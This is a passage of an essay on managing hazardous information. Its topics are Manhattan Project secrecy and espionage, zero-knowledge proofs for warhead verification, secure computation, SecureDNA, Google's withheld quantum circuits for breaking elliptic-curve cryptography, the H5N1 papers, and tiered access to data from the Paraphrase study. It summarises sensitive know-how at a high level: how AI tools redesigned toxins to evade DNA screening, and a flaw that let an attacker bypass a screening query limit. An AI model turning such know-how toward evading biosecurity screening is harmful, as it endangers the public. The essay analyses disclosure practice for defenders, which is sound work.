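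Groves thought it was safe to reveal which methods of producing bomb material had worked because people could soon have learned this from newspapers. Critics at the time objected that the general picture was the most useful part, since anyone who followed it would discover the details along the way. In Bostrom's terms, Groves released ideas and withheld data. The Soviet authorities quickly published a careful translation of the report. The writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn recalled reading the report in a prison camp and later describing it to cellmates in Moscow. One of them, an expert on the biological effects of radiation who had heard nothing about the bomb, could sometimes fill in what Solzhenitsyn had forgotten. This story also comes from a memoir, and filling gaps in a lecture is much easier than building a reactor, but it shows that an expert can recover missing details from an incomplete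 account.

After the war Groves asked Tolman to lead a committee of scientists on what else to release. Its members thought secrecy might be justified if war was likely within five or ten years but would weaken the country disastrously in the longer run. They also recommended that reviewers see only the parts of the declassification guide they needed, because the complete guide would give an overall picture of the project.

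The reviewers' own files could undo this precaution. Feynman says that one man who decided which documents to declassify got tired of walking to the library at Los Alamos and had every document in it copied into nine filing cabinets. While waiting for him, Feynman guessed the combination, 27-18-28, from the mathematical constant *e* (2.71828…), and it opened all nine cabinets.

### Kurchatov and the spies

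*Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II* describes Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet bomb project, as the scientific expert for atomic espionage under Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police. From 1943 Kurchatov read reports that spies had obtained in Britain and America, judged which parts were credible, and sent back questions for the spies. He also steered his colleagues towards promising methods without telling most of them where his advice came from.

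Kurchatov acted as a filter person, so his colleagues could neither expose a spy nor check his sources. They depended on his ability to recognise mistakes and planted information, and experiments still had to confirm the important claims. If American agents had intercepted his questions, they could also have learned which problems the Soviet physicists had not yet solved. Historians' accounts of how he handled his colleagues rely partly on what those colleagues remembered long afterwards.

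Some of the Soviets' best information came from inside Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had arrived with a group of British scientists, worked on the theory of the plutonium bomb and described its design to a Soviet courier in 1945. Feynman lived in the same dormitory and considered Fuchs a friend. When Feynman's wife died, he borrowed Fuchs's car, which he later learned Fuchs had used to deliver secrets.

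Stricter compartmentalization would not have kept information about the plutonium bomb from Fuchs, because he needed it to help design the bomb. Compartmentalization did more to limit David Greenglass, a Los Alamos machinist who also spied for the Soviet Union but could provide only rough sketches and partial descriptions.

Quist's rate of one deliberate leaker in 100,000 people would predict about five among the 500,000 who worked on the project. At Los Alamos, which had fewer than 10,000 people, it would give less than a one in ten chance of even one spy. There were at least three, including the young physicist Theodore Hall, so a project that relied on the average rate would have badly underestimated its risk. Quist based his rate on later decades, when the Soviet Union was an open enemy. During the war it was an ally, and some of the spies sympathised with it.

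In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a plutonium bomb that closely followed the American design. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, postwar American estimates of the time until a Soviet bomb test had ranged from two years to never, and the test shocked almost everyone. Soviet physicists could probably have built a bomb without spies, so espionage may have saved them only a year or two, but the American rules had failed to keep secret the design they were most meant to protect.

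The rules may still have delayed other countries. The general idea of an atomic bomb was never secret, and science journalists and science fiction authors were writing about it by the early 1940s (Wellerstein 2014, *Death dust, 1941*). Groves's rules could protect only the project's existence and its technical results. Germany did not build a bomb, but its physicists had made their mistake about carbon before Groves took charge, so his compartments cannot have caused that mistake.

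The project's success is also weak evidence that its secrecy rules helped. The United States had money, raw materials and many of the world's best physicists, and might have built the bomb as fast or faster with fewer barriers between its sites. Historians would need to compare similar work done with and without compartments. The closest comparison in these accounts is Feynman's calculating group, but its manager and method changed along with the secrecy.

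## Proving or computing something without revealing it

Kurchatov could filter the spies' reports only because he read them in full, and his colleagues could not check what he told them. Since the 1980s cryptographers have found ways to do some tasks without such a person. One group can prove a statement to another without showing the evidence, and several groups can compute an answer from their data without showing it to one another.

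### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives a general framework for such methods. An arrangement has structured transparency if it enforces a decision about who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with it. The secret ballot is an old example, since the public learns the count but nobody learns how a particular person voted. A bomb-sniffing dog is another, because its handler can learn that a bag is safe without opening it.

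Three problems make it hard to share information selectively. The copy problem is that people who receive information can usually copy it and use it as they like. The bundling problem is that one fact is often useless without others that make it credible. A driver who shows a licence to prove their age also reveals everything else on the card. Cutting out the date of birth would not help, because nobody would trust the scrap. A third party could inspect the licence and vouch for the driver's age, but this creates the recursive oversight problem, in which the overseer knows more than anyone else and somebody has to watch the overseer.

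Trask and colleagues divide a good solution into five parts:

- Input privacy means that people can process information without seeing it, as a postal worker delivers a sealed letter.
- Output privacy means that the recipient of a result can't work back from it to the inputs.
- Input verification lets the recipient check where the information came from, as a signature does.
- Output verification lets the recipient check that the processing was correct.
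- Flow governance gives everyone with a stake in the information some control over changes to the rules.

Privacy and verification usually conflict, because people check data by looking at it. Cryptography can sometimes provide both, but Trask and colleagues don't think it can ever truly solve the copy problem. They also warn that it enforces bad rules as well as good ones. A company could keep its users' data perfectly encrypted while computing on it, and still use the results to manipulate those users.

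### A proof in a corridor

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true that reveals nothing else. According to Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015), Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced such proofs in the 1980s. Textbooks often explain them with a story about a door in a cave, and the story is easy to adapt to the lock laboratory.

Suppose a corridor forms a ring with a single entrance, and a door with the weak lock blocks it at the far side. A designer from the laboratory walks in and turns left or right while the makers' engineer waits out of sight. The engineer then comes to the entrance, tosses a coin and calls out "left" or "right", and the designer has to come back from that side. A designer who can open the lock can always do this. An impostor can do it only if they happened to choose that side at the start, so the chance of succeeding *k* times in a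 row is

$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

After 20 rounds this is less than one in a million.

The engineer sees the designer come out on the side requested, but learns nothing about how the lock opened and can't use the session to convince anyone else. A film of the session would look the same if the two had agreed beforehand on which sides to call, so a thief who stole it couldn't tell whether the laboratory had defeated the lock. The designer could have saved time by going in on the left and coming out on the right in full view, but a film of that would have convinced anyone who saw it.

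In a real corridor, timing could still reveal something. If the designer takes 40 seconds longer whenever the door is in the way, the engineer learns how long the method takes. The designer should therefore make every round last the same time, just as the laboratory might send all its replies on a Friday.

If the laboratory wanted to publish a proof for anyone to check, there would be no engineer to toss the coin. The usual remedy, the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, derives the challenges from a hash of the prover's work. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes unpredictably whenever the file changes, so provers can't pick easy challenges. But they can make a small change and try again in private as often as they like. Twenty rounds would be far too few, because a cheat would need only about a million attempts, which a computer can make quickly.

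### Comparing warheads without measuring them

Physicists have adapted the same idea to nuclear disarmament. An inspector wants to confirm that an object about to be dismantled is a genuine warhead, but the host country can't reveal the warhead's design. Earlier proposals relied on an information barrier, a device that would measure the object and display only "pass" or "fail". The host would have to trust that the device kept no data, and the inspector that the host had not rigged it. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, argues that such barriers make inspections much more complex and are hard to certify.

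The same three researchers proposed an alternative in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), which avoids recording the secret data at all. It compares the test item with a reference warhead that the inspector already accepts as genuine:

1. The host secretly loads two sets of neutron detectors with a "negative" image of the reference warhead. Where many neutrons would get through, the host loads a low count, and where few would, a high one.
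2. The inspector chooses at random which set to use on which object.
3. Neutrons pass through each object and add to the counts already in the detectors.
4. If the objects are identical, every detector ends with about the same total.

Suppose the target total is 5,000. If the reference warhead lets 3,200 neutrons reach a detector at some point, the host preloads that detector with a count of 1,800. A genuine test item brings the count to 5,000, and the inspector cannot tell how much of it came from the warhead. A fake that let through 3,600 neutrons would give 5,400. The host could try to hide this by preloading 1,400 in one set of detectors, but the inspector might use that set on the reference warhead, which would then read 4,600.

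A cheating host therefore has a 1/2 chance of escaping detection in one round and a 1/32 chance of escaping it in all five rounds. In slides from a talk at Los Alamos, Glaser and Goldston (2015) give the inspector's confidence after five rounds as 95%, slightly below the 97% this implies.

The protocol protects only a host who is honest and careful. If the two objects differ, or somebody misaligns one, the images don't cancel and the inspector sees part of the pattern. The inspector depends on the reference warhead being genuine, because two identical fakes would pass every round.

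Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the idea using detectors without electronics, so neither side had to trust circuitry in the detectors. They showed that they could confirm two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition, and described this as a possible basis for inspecting real weapons.

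A later experiment used a different physical effect and a secret filter that the host places in the beam with the object. According to *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, inspectors could at most work out the combined mass and isotopes of the object and the filter. The method falls slightly short of zero knowledge because this gives inspectors an upper limit for the object alone, but the host can make that limit uninformative by using a thicker filter.

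### Adding numbers and comparing lists

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result from their private data without showing the data to each other or to a third party. Suppose three lock makers want to know how many unexplained burglaries their customers have reported in total, but none will tell its competitors its figure. Each maker splits its figure into three numbers below 1,000. It picks two at random and chooses the third so that the last three digits of the sum equal the figure. It keeps one number and sends one to each of the other makers.

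| | Held by maker A | Held by maker B | Held by maker C | Private figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From maker A | 431 | 816 | 765 | 12 |
| From maker B | 250 | 604 | 153 | 7 |
| From maker C | 902 | 377 | 741 | 20 |
| Sum, last three digits | 583 | 797 | 659 | 39 |

Each maker announces only the sum of the shares it holds. The three sums, 583, 797 and 659, add up to 2,039, whose last three digits, 039, give the total of 39. The shares each maker receives look random, and the announced sums reveal nothing beyond the total.

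The total still reveals something. Maker A knows its own figure was 12, so it can work out that the other two had 27 between them. With only two makers, each could subtract its own figure from the total and find the other's, however good the cryptography. Output privacy requires a separate technique, such as differential privacy, which adds random error to a result so that it reveals only a limited amount about any one entry. The method also does not show whether a maker has entered its true figure.

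Parties can compute much more than sums this way, but they must send each other many messages. Trask and colleagues compare this approach with homomorphic encryption, in which one party computes directly on encrypted data. Homomorphic encryption needs fewer messages but heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks.

Private set intersection would let the laboratory compare its list of weak lock models with a maker's list of models that burglars have opened without damage, while revealing only the overlap. Exchanging hashes of the entries would not keep the rest private, because only 1,000 models of lock exist and either side could hash them all to work out the other's list.

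One remedy is for each side to scramble the entries with a secret number. The laboratory chooses *a* and the maker chooses *b*. They turn each entry into a number *x* by an agreed rule, and do the arithmetic modulo a large prime, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by it. The laboratory raises its entries to the power *a* and sends them to the maker, who raises the results to the power *b*. The maker's list goes through the same two steps in the opposite order. Since

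$$(x^a)^b = (x^b)^a$$

an entry on both lists produces the same result both times. The other entries look random, and neither side can test guesses without the other's secret number.

Each side still learns the length of the other's list. A maker could also cheat by entering all 1,000 models, and the overlap would then be the laboratory's whole list. The two sides therefore need to agree on a maximum number of entries and stop each other from getting around it by repeating the comparison.

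### SecureDNA

Companies that make DNA to order want to refuse orders for parts of dangerous viruses, but an order may contain a customer's trade secrets, and a public list of hazards would draw attention to the worst ones. SecureDNA, a free screening system, tries to keep both the orders and the list hidden. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips et al., 2024) describes how it works.

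The company's software cuts an order into short pieces and disguises each with a random number. It sends the disguised pieces to a group of computers called keyservers, which scramble them with a secret key. The software then removes the random numbers, so that the pieces are scrambled only by the key, and sends them to a database of hazards scrambled in the same way. If any piece matches, the company should refuse the order unless the customer has permission.

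| Party | What it puts in | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists who report hazards | Dangerous sequences | Nothing about the orders |
| The company | An order in disguised pieces | Whether any piece matches a hazard |
| The keyservers | Shares of the secret key | Nothing about the sequences |
| The database | Scrambled hazards | The order's length, any matches, and possibly whether orders have pieces in common |

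Anyone who held the key could scramble every possible piece and read both the orders and the list. The designers therefore split the key into shares held by several keyservers. In one arrangement, any three of five servers can scramble a piece together, but the shares held by any two reveal nothing about the key. The servers regularly replace their shares, so a thief would have to break into three of them between replacements. They also limit how many pieces a company can submit, so it cannot test every possibility.

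Baum and colleagues tested the system on past orders from the United States, Europe and China, totaling 67 million base pairs of DNA. It would have denied 0.41% of the genes. They found that every denied gene came from a pathogen closely related to the hazard it matched. This is good evidence that the system raises few false alarms, but a test on ordinary orders doesn't measure how many hazards it would miss. The system also does nothing about companies that choose not to use it.

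Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, found a weakness without breaking the cryptography. The company's software could verify the servers it connected to, but the servers could not reliably verify which company was connecting. An attacker who controlled a server that a company connected to could pose as that company and bypass the query limit that helps keep the hazard list secret. Sherman and colleagues reported the weakness and proposed a fix, which the SecureDNA team adopted in version 1.1.0 of the software.

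The team replied that it also relied on monitoring to catch suspicious behaviour, and that hiding the list was not very important because most known hazards are already in public documents. Sherman and colleagues still consider hiding the list an important goal, and note that a much simpler system would work if it could be public. Secrecy probably matters most for the few newly discovered hazards that are not yet widely known. Baum and colleagues intended that nobody should hold the whole list in readable form, but Sherman and colleagues describe a curator who does.

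### Google's hidden circuits

Elliptic curves protect web traffic, electronic passports and most cryptocurrencies. A user's private key is a secret number, and the public key is a point on a curve calculated from it. No ordinary computer can calculate the private key from the public key in a reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could, using an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. Nobody has built one that large, but the size required affects how soon everyone has to switch to other methods, known as post-quantum cryptography.

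*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), published at the end of March, gave new estimates of the quantum computing resources needed to break the 256-bit elliptic curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. The team, mostly from Google Quantum AI, had designed two quantum circuits, which are sequences of operations for a quantum computer. One needs fewer than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other fewer than 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. A logical qubit is a unit of quantum memory that many physical qubits together protect against errors. Toffoli gates are resource-intensive operations that largely determine the running time. The best earlier design with a comparable number of gates needed about 200 million Toffoli gates and roughly twice as many qubits.

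The team calculated that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits would be enough on hardware like a scaled-up version of Google's own, nearly 20 times fewer than in earlier estimates. The attack would take 18 to 23 minutes, but an attacker could do the first half in advance and finish 9 to 12 minutes after seeing a public key. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so the attacker might be able to redirect a payment before it went through.

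Google researchers had previously published such circuits in full. This time they withheld the circuits because they thought somebody was now more likely to use the details for an attack. In computer security, researchers often keep a flaw secret for a few months until others have repaired it, but replacing the cryptography of a whole currency takes much longer. The team still wanted to publish the estimates, because people who thought an attack needed a far larger machine might wait too long to prepare. But people could dismiss an unsupported estimate as guesswork, or lose confidence in a currency without good reason. Babbush and Neven (2026) said in Google's announcement, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, that they had consulted the US government, and they urged other research teams to follow their example.

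The team therefore published zero-knowledge proofs that it had the circuits. Each proof covers point addition, the step of the attack that needs the most computation, which the algorithm performs 28 times. For the circuit with fewer qubits, the proof gives upper limits of 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million gates. Each addition also needs about 200,000 gates to look up values, so the whole attack takes about 81 million gates (28 × 2.9 million), which is within the published estimate.

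To make the proofs, Google's team wrote a program that simulates a circuit, counts its gates and qubits, and checks the circuit's answers on 9,024 test inputs. They ran it in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that can prove what a program did without revealing its input, which here was the circuit. The computer security firm Trail of Bits gives a simple example of a program that adds two secret numbers in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*. Anyone can check that the answer was 5, but not whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

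The test inputs came from a hash of the circuit, so the team could not choose easy ones. If a circuit gave wrong answers for more than 1% of all inputs, its chance of passing every test would be at most

$$0.99^{9024} \approx 2^{-130}$$

This is small enough that someone cheating could not succeed by changing the circuit slightly and trying again. Shor's algorithm tolerates a few errors, so a circuit that is right 99% of the time is good enough for it.

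Babbush and colleagues acknowledged that their statement gave away two facts about their method, both of which other researchers would have expected. They also noted the irony that the proof system itself relies on elliptic curves, so someone with a large quantum computer could forge the proofs.

### The forged proof

About two weeks later, in April, Trail of Bits forged a proof for a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, without needing a quantum computer. Google's original checking software accepted the proof, although no such circuit can exist.

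The forgers had exploited two mistakes in Google's program. To save computing time, the program did not check that every instruction in the secret circuit was valid. The forgers used invalid instructions that performed a Toffoli operation but skipped the step that counted it. The program also let an operation use the same qubit as both input and output, which let the forgers erase a qubit. Quantum circuits can't do this because their gates must be reversible. With erasure allowed, the forgers could build most of the calculation from ordinary logic.

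Google corrected the program, and Babbush and colleagues released a revised paper on 15 April. Trail of Bits accepted that Google's scientific claims were unaffected. The mathematics of the proof system had also worked as intended, since it correctly proved that the program had run and reported no gates, but the program's count was wrong. Trail of Bits could find the mistakes only because Google had published the simulator and clear instructions for using it, so keeping the circuit secret made it more important to publish the checking software. The firm concluded that such proofs still require trust, but in programming languages, compilers and cryptographers instead of scientific experts.

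### The circuits rebuilt

About two months after Google's paper, Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published circuits of nearly the same size, with a full description and code, in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). These circuits use slightly more qubits and slightly fewer gates than Google's.

*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later open contest of the same name, in which more than 100 contributors, working with AI agents, further improved a point-addition circuit and posted each verified advance for others to build on. Their best entry by 26 July used 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million gates. The contest task was slightly easier than the one Shor's algorithm requires, so they also built a version that does the full task.

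| Point-addition circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | No |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | No |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Yes |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | Yes |
| ECDSA.Fail, version for the full task | 1,162 | 1.7 million | Yes |

Long and colleagues caution that the circuits have different interfaces and that their designers count resources differently, so the last row does not prove a strict improvement. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both their paper and Google's earlier one.

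Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who had found the improvement, congratulated Schrottenloher at once. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) explains that he had originally meant to publish the circuits, but others questioned whether this was wise, and the proofs were a compromise. He compares secrets to lies, because keeping one requires keeping another, and he had not expected this secret to last even a year because the team had already published the main idea. The most resource-intensive part of point addition is a kind of multiplication, and a few months earlier the team had described a better way to do it in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Schrottenloher credits the main idea of his circuits to that paper.

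Gidney thinks the method would have failed even without the earlier paper, for three reasons. Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and quantum computing is such a small field that wide publicity could multiply the number working on it by a hundred. He mentions that people were setting up a public challenge as a direct result of the paper. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find. The mathematician George Dantzig once solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Finally, criminals and governments can learn from the proof whom to threaten for the answer. In Bostrom's terms, these are an attention hazard, an idea hazard and a knowing-too-much hazard.

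Schrottenloher's success doesn't show how much each of these contributed. He had the earlier paper to work from and was a specialist in this kind of circuit. He might have found the same design without Google's announcement, although he would have had less reason to look for it and no figures to aim at. The third reason is still hypothetical, since the circuits are useless to a thief until somebody builds a computer that can run them.

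That also makes it hard to see what the secrecy achieved. To protect anyone, it would have had to last until users had replaced their cryptography, which will take years. A two-month delay made no difference to attackers who had no machine to run the circuits on. Jeffrey Burdges had predicted something similar in April. Replying to Simon (2026) in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, a mailing-list discussion among cryptographers, he argued that a capable attacker could always hire people to reproduce the result.

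### Whether the proof helped defenders

Gidney now considers the benefits of the proofs negligible and concludes, "We should just publish openly." He seems right if the alternative is publishing the circuits, but the proofs helped defenders more than a bare estimate would have. Simon had begun the mailing-list discussion by saying that he usually doubted claims of attacks whose details the researchers withheld. The proof let a sceptic check the central claim within minutes of downloading the files, instead of waiting two months for someone to rebuild the circuits.

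Some defenders acted on Google's paper. In *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, the cryptography firm Symbolic Software told its clients to use post-quantum methods in all new systems, citing Google's paper as the reason for urgency. The firm reasoned that a client who changed too early would waste some effort, while one who changed too late could lose its keys and data for good. But it also complained that outsiders could check only the claim Google had chosen to prove, and could not look for mistakes in the design or improve it. The proof did not cover the rest of Shor's algorithm or the estimate of 500,000 physical qubits, which assumes that low error rates will hold in machines far larger than any yet built.

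The consultant Marin Ivezic thinks the open circuits gave security teams the verifiable, reproducible designs they had needed in March. In *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026), he calls it a contradiction to hide a circuit while publishing the resources it needs, in a field where everyone builds on the same published methods. This argument is stronger for Google's circuits, which solved a problem that other specialists could also solve, than for secrets that rivals can't derive from published work. For example, a proof that somebody knows a randomly chosen password doesn't help anyone guess it, because there is no better method to discover.

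### What the lock laboratory could prove

The lock laboratory's method is more like Google's circuits than like a password. Thieves could still learn from a published proof which lock to study, just as they could from a warning with the drawing blacked out. The laboratory would do better to run the corridor proof privately with the makers. That would give the makers good reason to prepare a new part, and an employee of theirs who wanted to sell the news could not prove it with a film of the exchange.

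A published proof would also need a computer model of the lock, and mistakes in the model could make the proof worthless. The model might let a tool pass through solid steel, much as Google's program let circuits erase qubits. Or it might describe last year's alloy, and the laboratory would have proved only that it could open a discontinued lock. The proof system would not detect either mistake, because it shows only that the method works in the model. Other people would have to inspect the model, and its details might suggest which part of the lock was weak.

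The laboratory can limit what it gives away by proving a less specific claim. Suppose it replaces the single door in the corridor with ten doors side by side, each with a different model of lock. A designer who can open at least one of them can still return from whichever side the engineer calls. The engineer learns that at least one of the ten models is weak, but not which, as long as the doors are out of sight and the designer leaves no trace on them. Cryptographers can build digital proofs that work the same way. But the makers would have to prepare repairs for ten models when only one needed it, and anyone who heard about the test would still know that somebody could open one of them.

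## Intermediaries, tiered access and embargoes

The lock laboratory can use the corridor proof to convince the makers that it has a method, but a factory cannot learn from such a proof how to make the new pin. When people need the hazardous material itself, somebody has to decide who may have it. If the laboratory decides alone, the makers may suspect it of favouring one of them, and researchers who doubt its findings would have to ask the laboratory for the evidence they need to dispute those findings.

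Suppose the laboratory and ten makers ask an independent testing institute to hold the drawing and everyone's test records. If all 11 dealt with each other directly, they would need 55 agreements (11 × 10/2), but through the institute they need only 11. The makers no longer have to trust each other, but they must all trust the institute to guard the material and judge requests fairly.

The institute also becomes a target. If thieves have a 1% chance each year of breaking into any one of these organisations, keeping a copy of a maker's secret at the institute raises the secret's yearly chance of theft from 1% to about 2%. Thieves will probably try harder to break into the institute, because it holds every maker's records. Secret sharing and similar cryptography can replace the institute for some calculations, but not for people who need to read the drawing.

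### The parts of a scheme

A working scheme for tiered access usually has six parts.

| Part | Purpose | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Establishes who is asking | A real scientist may still mean harm |
| Statement of purpose | Shows which material the applicant needs | Dishonest applicants lie, and honest ones reveal their plans |
| Reviewing committee | Decides whether the purpose justifies the risk | Its members may know no more than the applicant about a narrow subject |
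| Levels of material | Gives most applicants what they need without the worst parts | The lower levels may help someone work out the upper ones |
| Use agreement | Forbids the recipient to pass the material on | A court can punish a breach but cannot undo it |
| Date of review | Ends restrictions that no longer protect anyone | Nobody may remember to do it |

Suppose that 500 people apply and five of them mean harm. The committee has a 90% chance of refusing each malicious applicant and a 5% chance of refusing each honest one. It will turn away about 25 honest people and four or five malicious ones, and the chance that at least one malicious applicant gets the material is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). If a second, independent committee must also approve each request, that chance falls to about 5%, but the number of honest people refused rises to about 48. The extra refusals may be worth it for the most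 hazardous material but probably aren't for the rest, which is the main reason to have levels of access.

If a perfect committee approved every honest applicant, nearly 500 people would still hold the material, and any of them could lose it or be careless with it.

Outsiders can't judge a committee unless it publishes something about its decisions. Medical research has two examples. *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)* describes an intermediary between the owners of clinical trial data and the researchers who want it, which publishes every request and decision. Vivli's *Reasons for Denial of Data Requests* lists refused requests by company, with the reason for each. These schemes handle patients' data, not weapons, and a full public list of requests for hazardous material would show what each applicant was working on. But a committee could publish how many requests it had refused, and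 why, without naming anyone.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams separately altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin sent one to *Nature*. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Officials said they would find a way to give those details to people with a legitimate need, such as health workers who watch wild flu viruses for the same mutations. The editor of *Science* replied that the journal's response would depend heavily on a written plan for sharing the details.

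Nobody produced a restricted-access system in time. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 people together in Geneva to discuss the two papers. They could not agree on who would hold the details, who would qualify to see them or on what conditions, and they favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

American law made it harder to set up a restricted channel. The public can request unclassified government records under the Freedom of Information Act, so an agency that held the details might have had to release them. Classifying the details would have kept them from foreign health officials, who had some of the best reasons to see them. Export rules exempt research that scientists publish openly, so sending a restricted paper abroad might have required a licence.

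The board reviewed revised versions of both papers at the end of March. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. By then Fouchier had made it clear that ferrets did not die when they caught his virus through the air, though many people had assumed they did. The board concluded that the papers would not immediately enable anyone to do harm, and that knowledge of the mutations might help health officials spot a dangerous virus early. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June.

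It is unclear how much the new information contributed to this reversal. In December the board could recommend a compromise because it expected somebody to build the channel. By March it had few options besides publishing everything or suppressing the details. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to favour publication. Redaction might also have achieved little by then, since Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta the previous September, and editors, reviewers and officials had read the manuscripts.

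### The Paraphrase study

In October 2025 *Science* published a paper on the software that DNA companies use to check orders for dangerous sequences, but only approved applicants could get the paper's most sensitive data. In the autumn of 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann had found that AI tools could redesign a known toxin, ricin, so that the software no longer recognised it. They worked only on computers. Since nobody made the proteins, nobody knows how many would have been toxic, as The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) points out.

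Horvitz and his colleagues described on a Microsoft Research podcast how they told other people about the problem, in widening circles.

| When | Who was told | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Two DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies | Redesigned sequences to test their screening |
| Soon afterwards | A few trusted contacts, some of them in the US government | A short paper on the first results |
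| Late 2023 to mid-2024 | A response team that included makers of screening software | What they needed to repair and retest the software |
| About July 2024 | Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body | The weakness, the repair and where to get it |
| December 2024 | The public | A preprint without many of the details |
| October 2025 | Readers of *Science* | A fuller paper, with the rest available on application |

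The Tech reports that four companies tested the first sequences, but Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* names only two, which the team approached through their chief executives and chief scientists. The Tech also quotes Horvitz describing a workshop in October 2023 where a biosecurity official from the National Security Council held up the first paper and told him he probably didn't want to distribute it.

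Jake Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, a company that makes screening software, joined the response team and asked the others whom they could safely tell. According to Microsoft, they reasoned that anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to be worth including. Such a person would gain little from the details, but they might never have thought of trying the experiment, so hearing about it could still be an idea hazard. Being skilled also doesn't make someone trustworthy. The group stayed small. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists 12 contributors from eight organisations, though this leaves out the officials and company staff who also knew.

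Wittmann says on the podcast that all the major screening platforms had a patch within a week or two. The team then tested the patched software on redesigned versions of 72 proteins, to make sure that it recognised more than ricin, before telling the industry body. Deciding what to publish took another year and a half to nearly two years. Some of the experts the team consulted wanted everything published so that others could build defences, and some thought that nobody should ever share such information.

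According to The Tech, *Science* rejected the first version of the paper because it was too vague to reproduce. The team had left out sensitive details and explained why, but the peer reviewers asked for some of them. The team then suggested that another organisation hold the details permanently and decide who could have them, and chose the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva.

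Horvitz describes the arrangement in Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology*. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of secrecy. The rules provide for releasing material once the risk has fallen, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft's team gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the arrangement indefinitely.

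The team decided what belonged in the archive by asking what each item would let somebody do that they could not already do with public tools. Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, says this comparison let them make more of the material public, and the final paper contains a lot that the preprint left out. The team sorted the remaining material into three tiers. The first holds the redesigned sequences, the second adds whether the software caught each of them, and the third holds the computer code.

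Alexanian describes approval as the default, with the checks used to find reasons for refusal. Applicants from a recognisable institution should have little trouble, and others can explain why they lack such an affiliation. IBBIS gives refused applicants its reasons, and they can reply. This approach should reduce the number of honest people turned away, but it would probably also let in a malicious scientist with a university post and a plausible project.

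There is little evidence of how the scheme works in practice. Horvitz and his colleagues described it in the month it opened, too early to have useful figures on requests. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) again withheld its supplementary data and directed readers to IBBIS, so the scheme was still in use in July 2026. But the paper does not say how many people had applied or been successful, and without such figures outsiders can hardly tell whether the archive admits everyone or no one.

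The intermediary is also less independent than it could be. Alexanian co-wrote both papers, and the team whose data the archive holds also funded it. A researcher who suspected that the study exaggerated the danger would have to ask an author's employer for the evidence. This is a good reason for IBBIS to publish its refusals, as Vivli does.

Horvitz's team succeeded where the American officials had failed partly because it had more time. The officials had about three months, with two journals waiting. The team also gave its data to a private body outside the United States, which does not have to answer American requests for government records. And the DNA companies had repaired their software before the problem became public, whereas no similar fix could protect people from a new flu virus.

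The hazardous part was also easier to separate from the screening paper than from the flu papers. Readers can understand that screening software failed, and how badly, without seeing thousands of sequences. In the flu papers, the mutations were the main result, and the health officials who most needed them worked in many countries. A scheme like the one at IBBIS might have kept the flu data safe in 2012, but far more people would have needed approval, and quickly.

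### Sharing across a classified boundary

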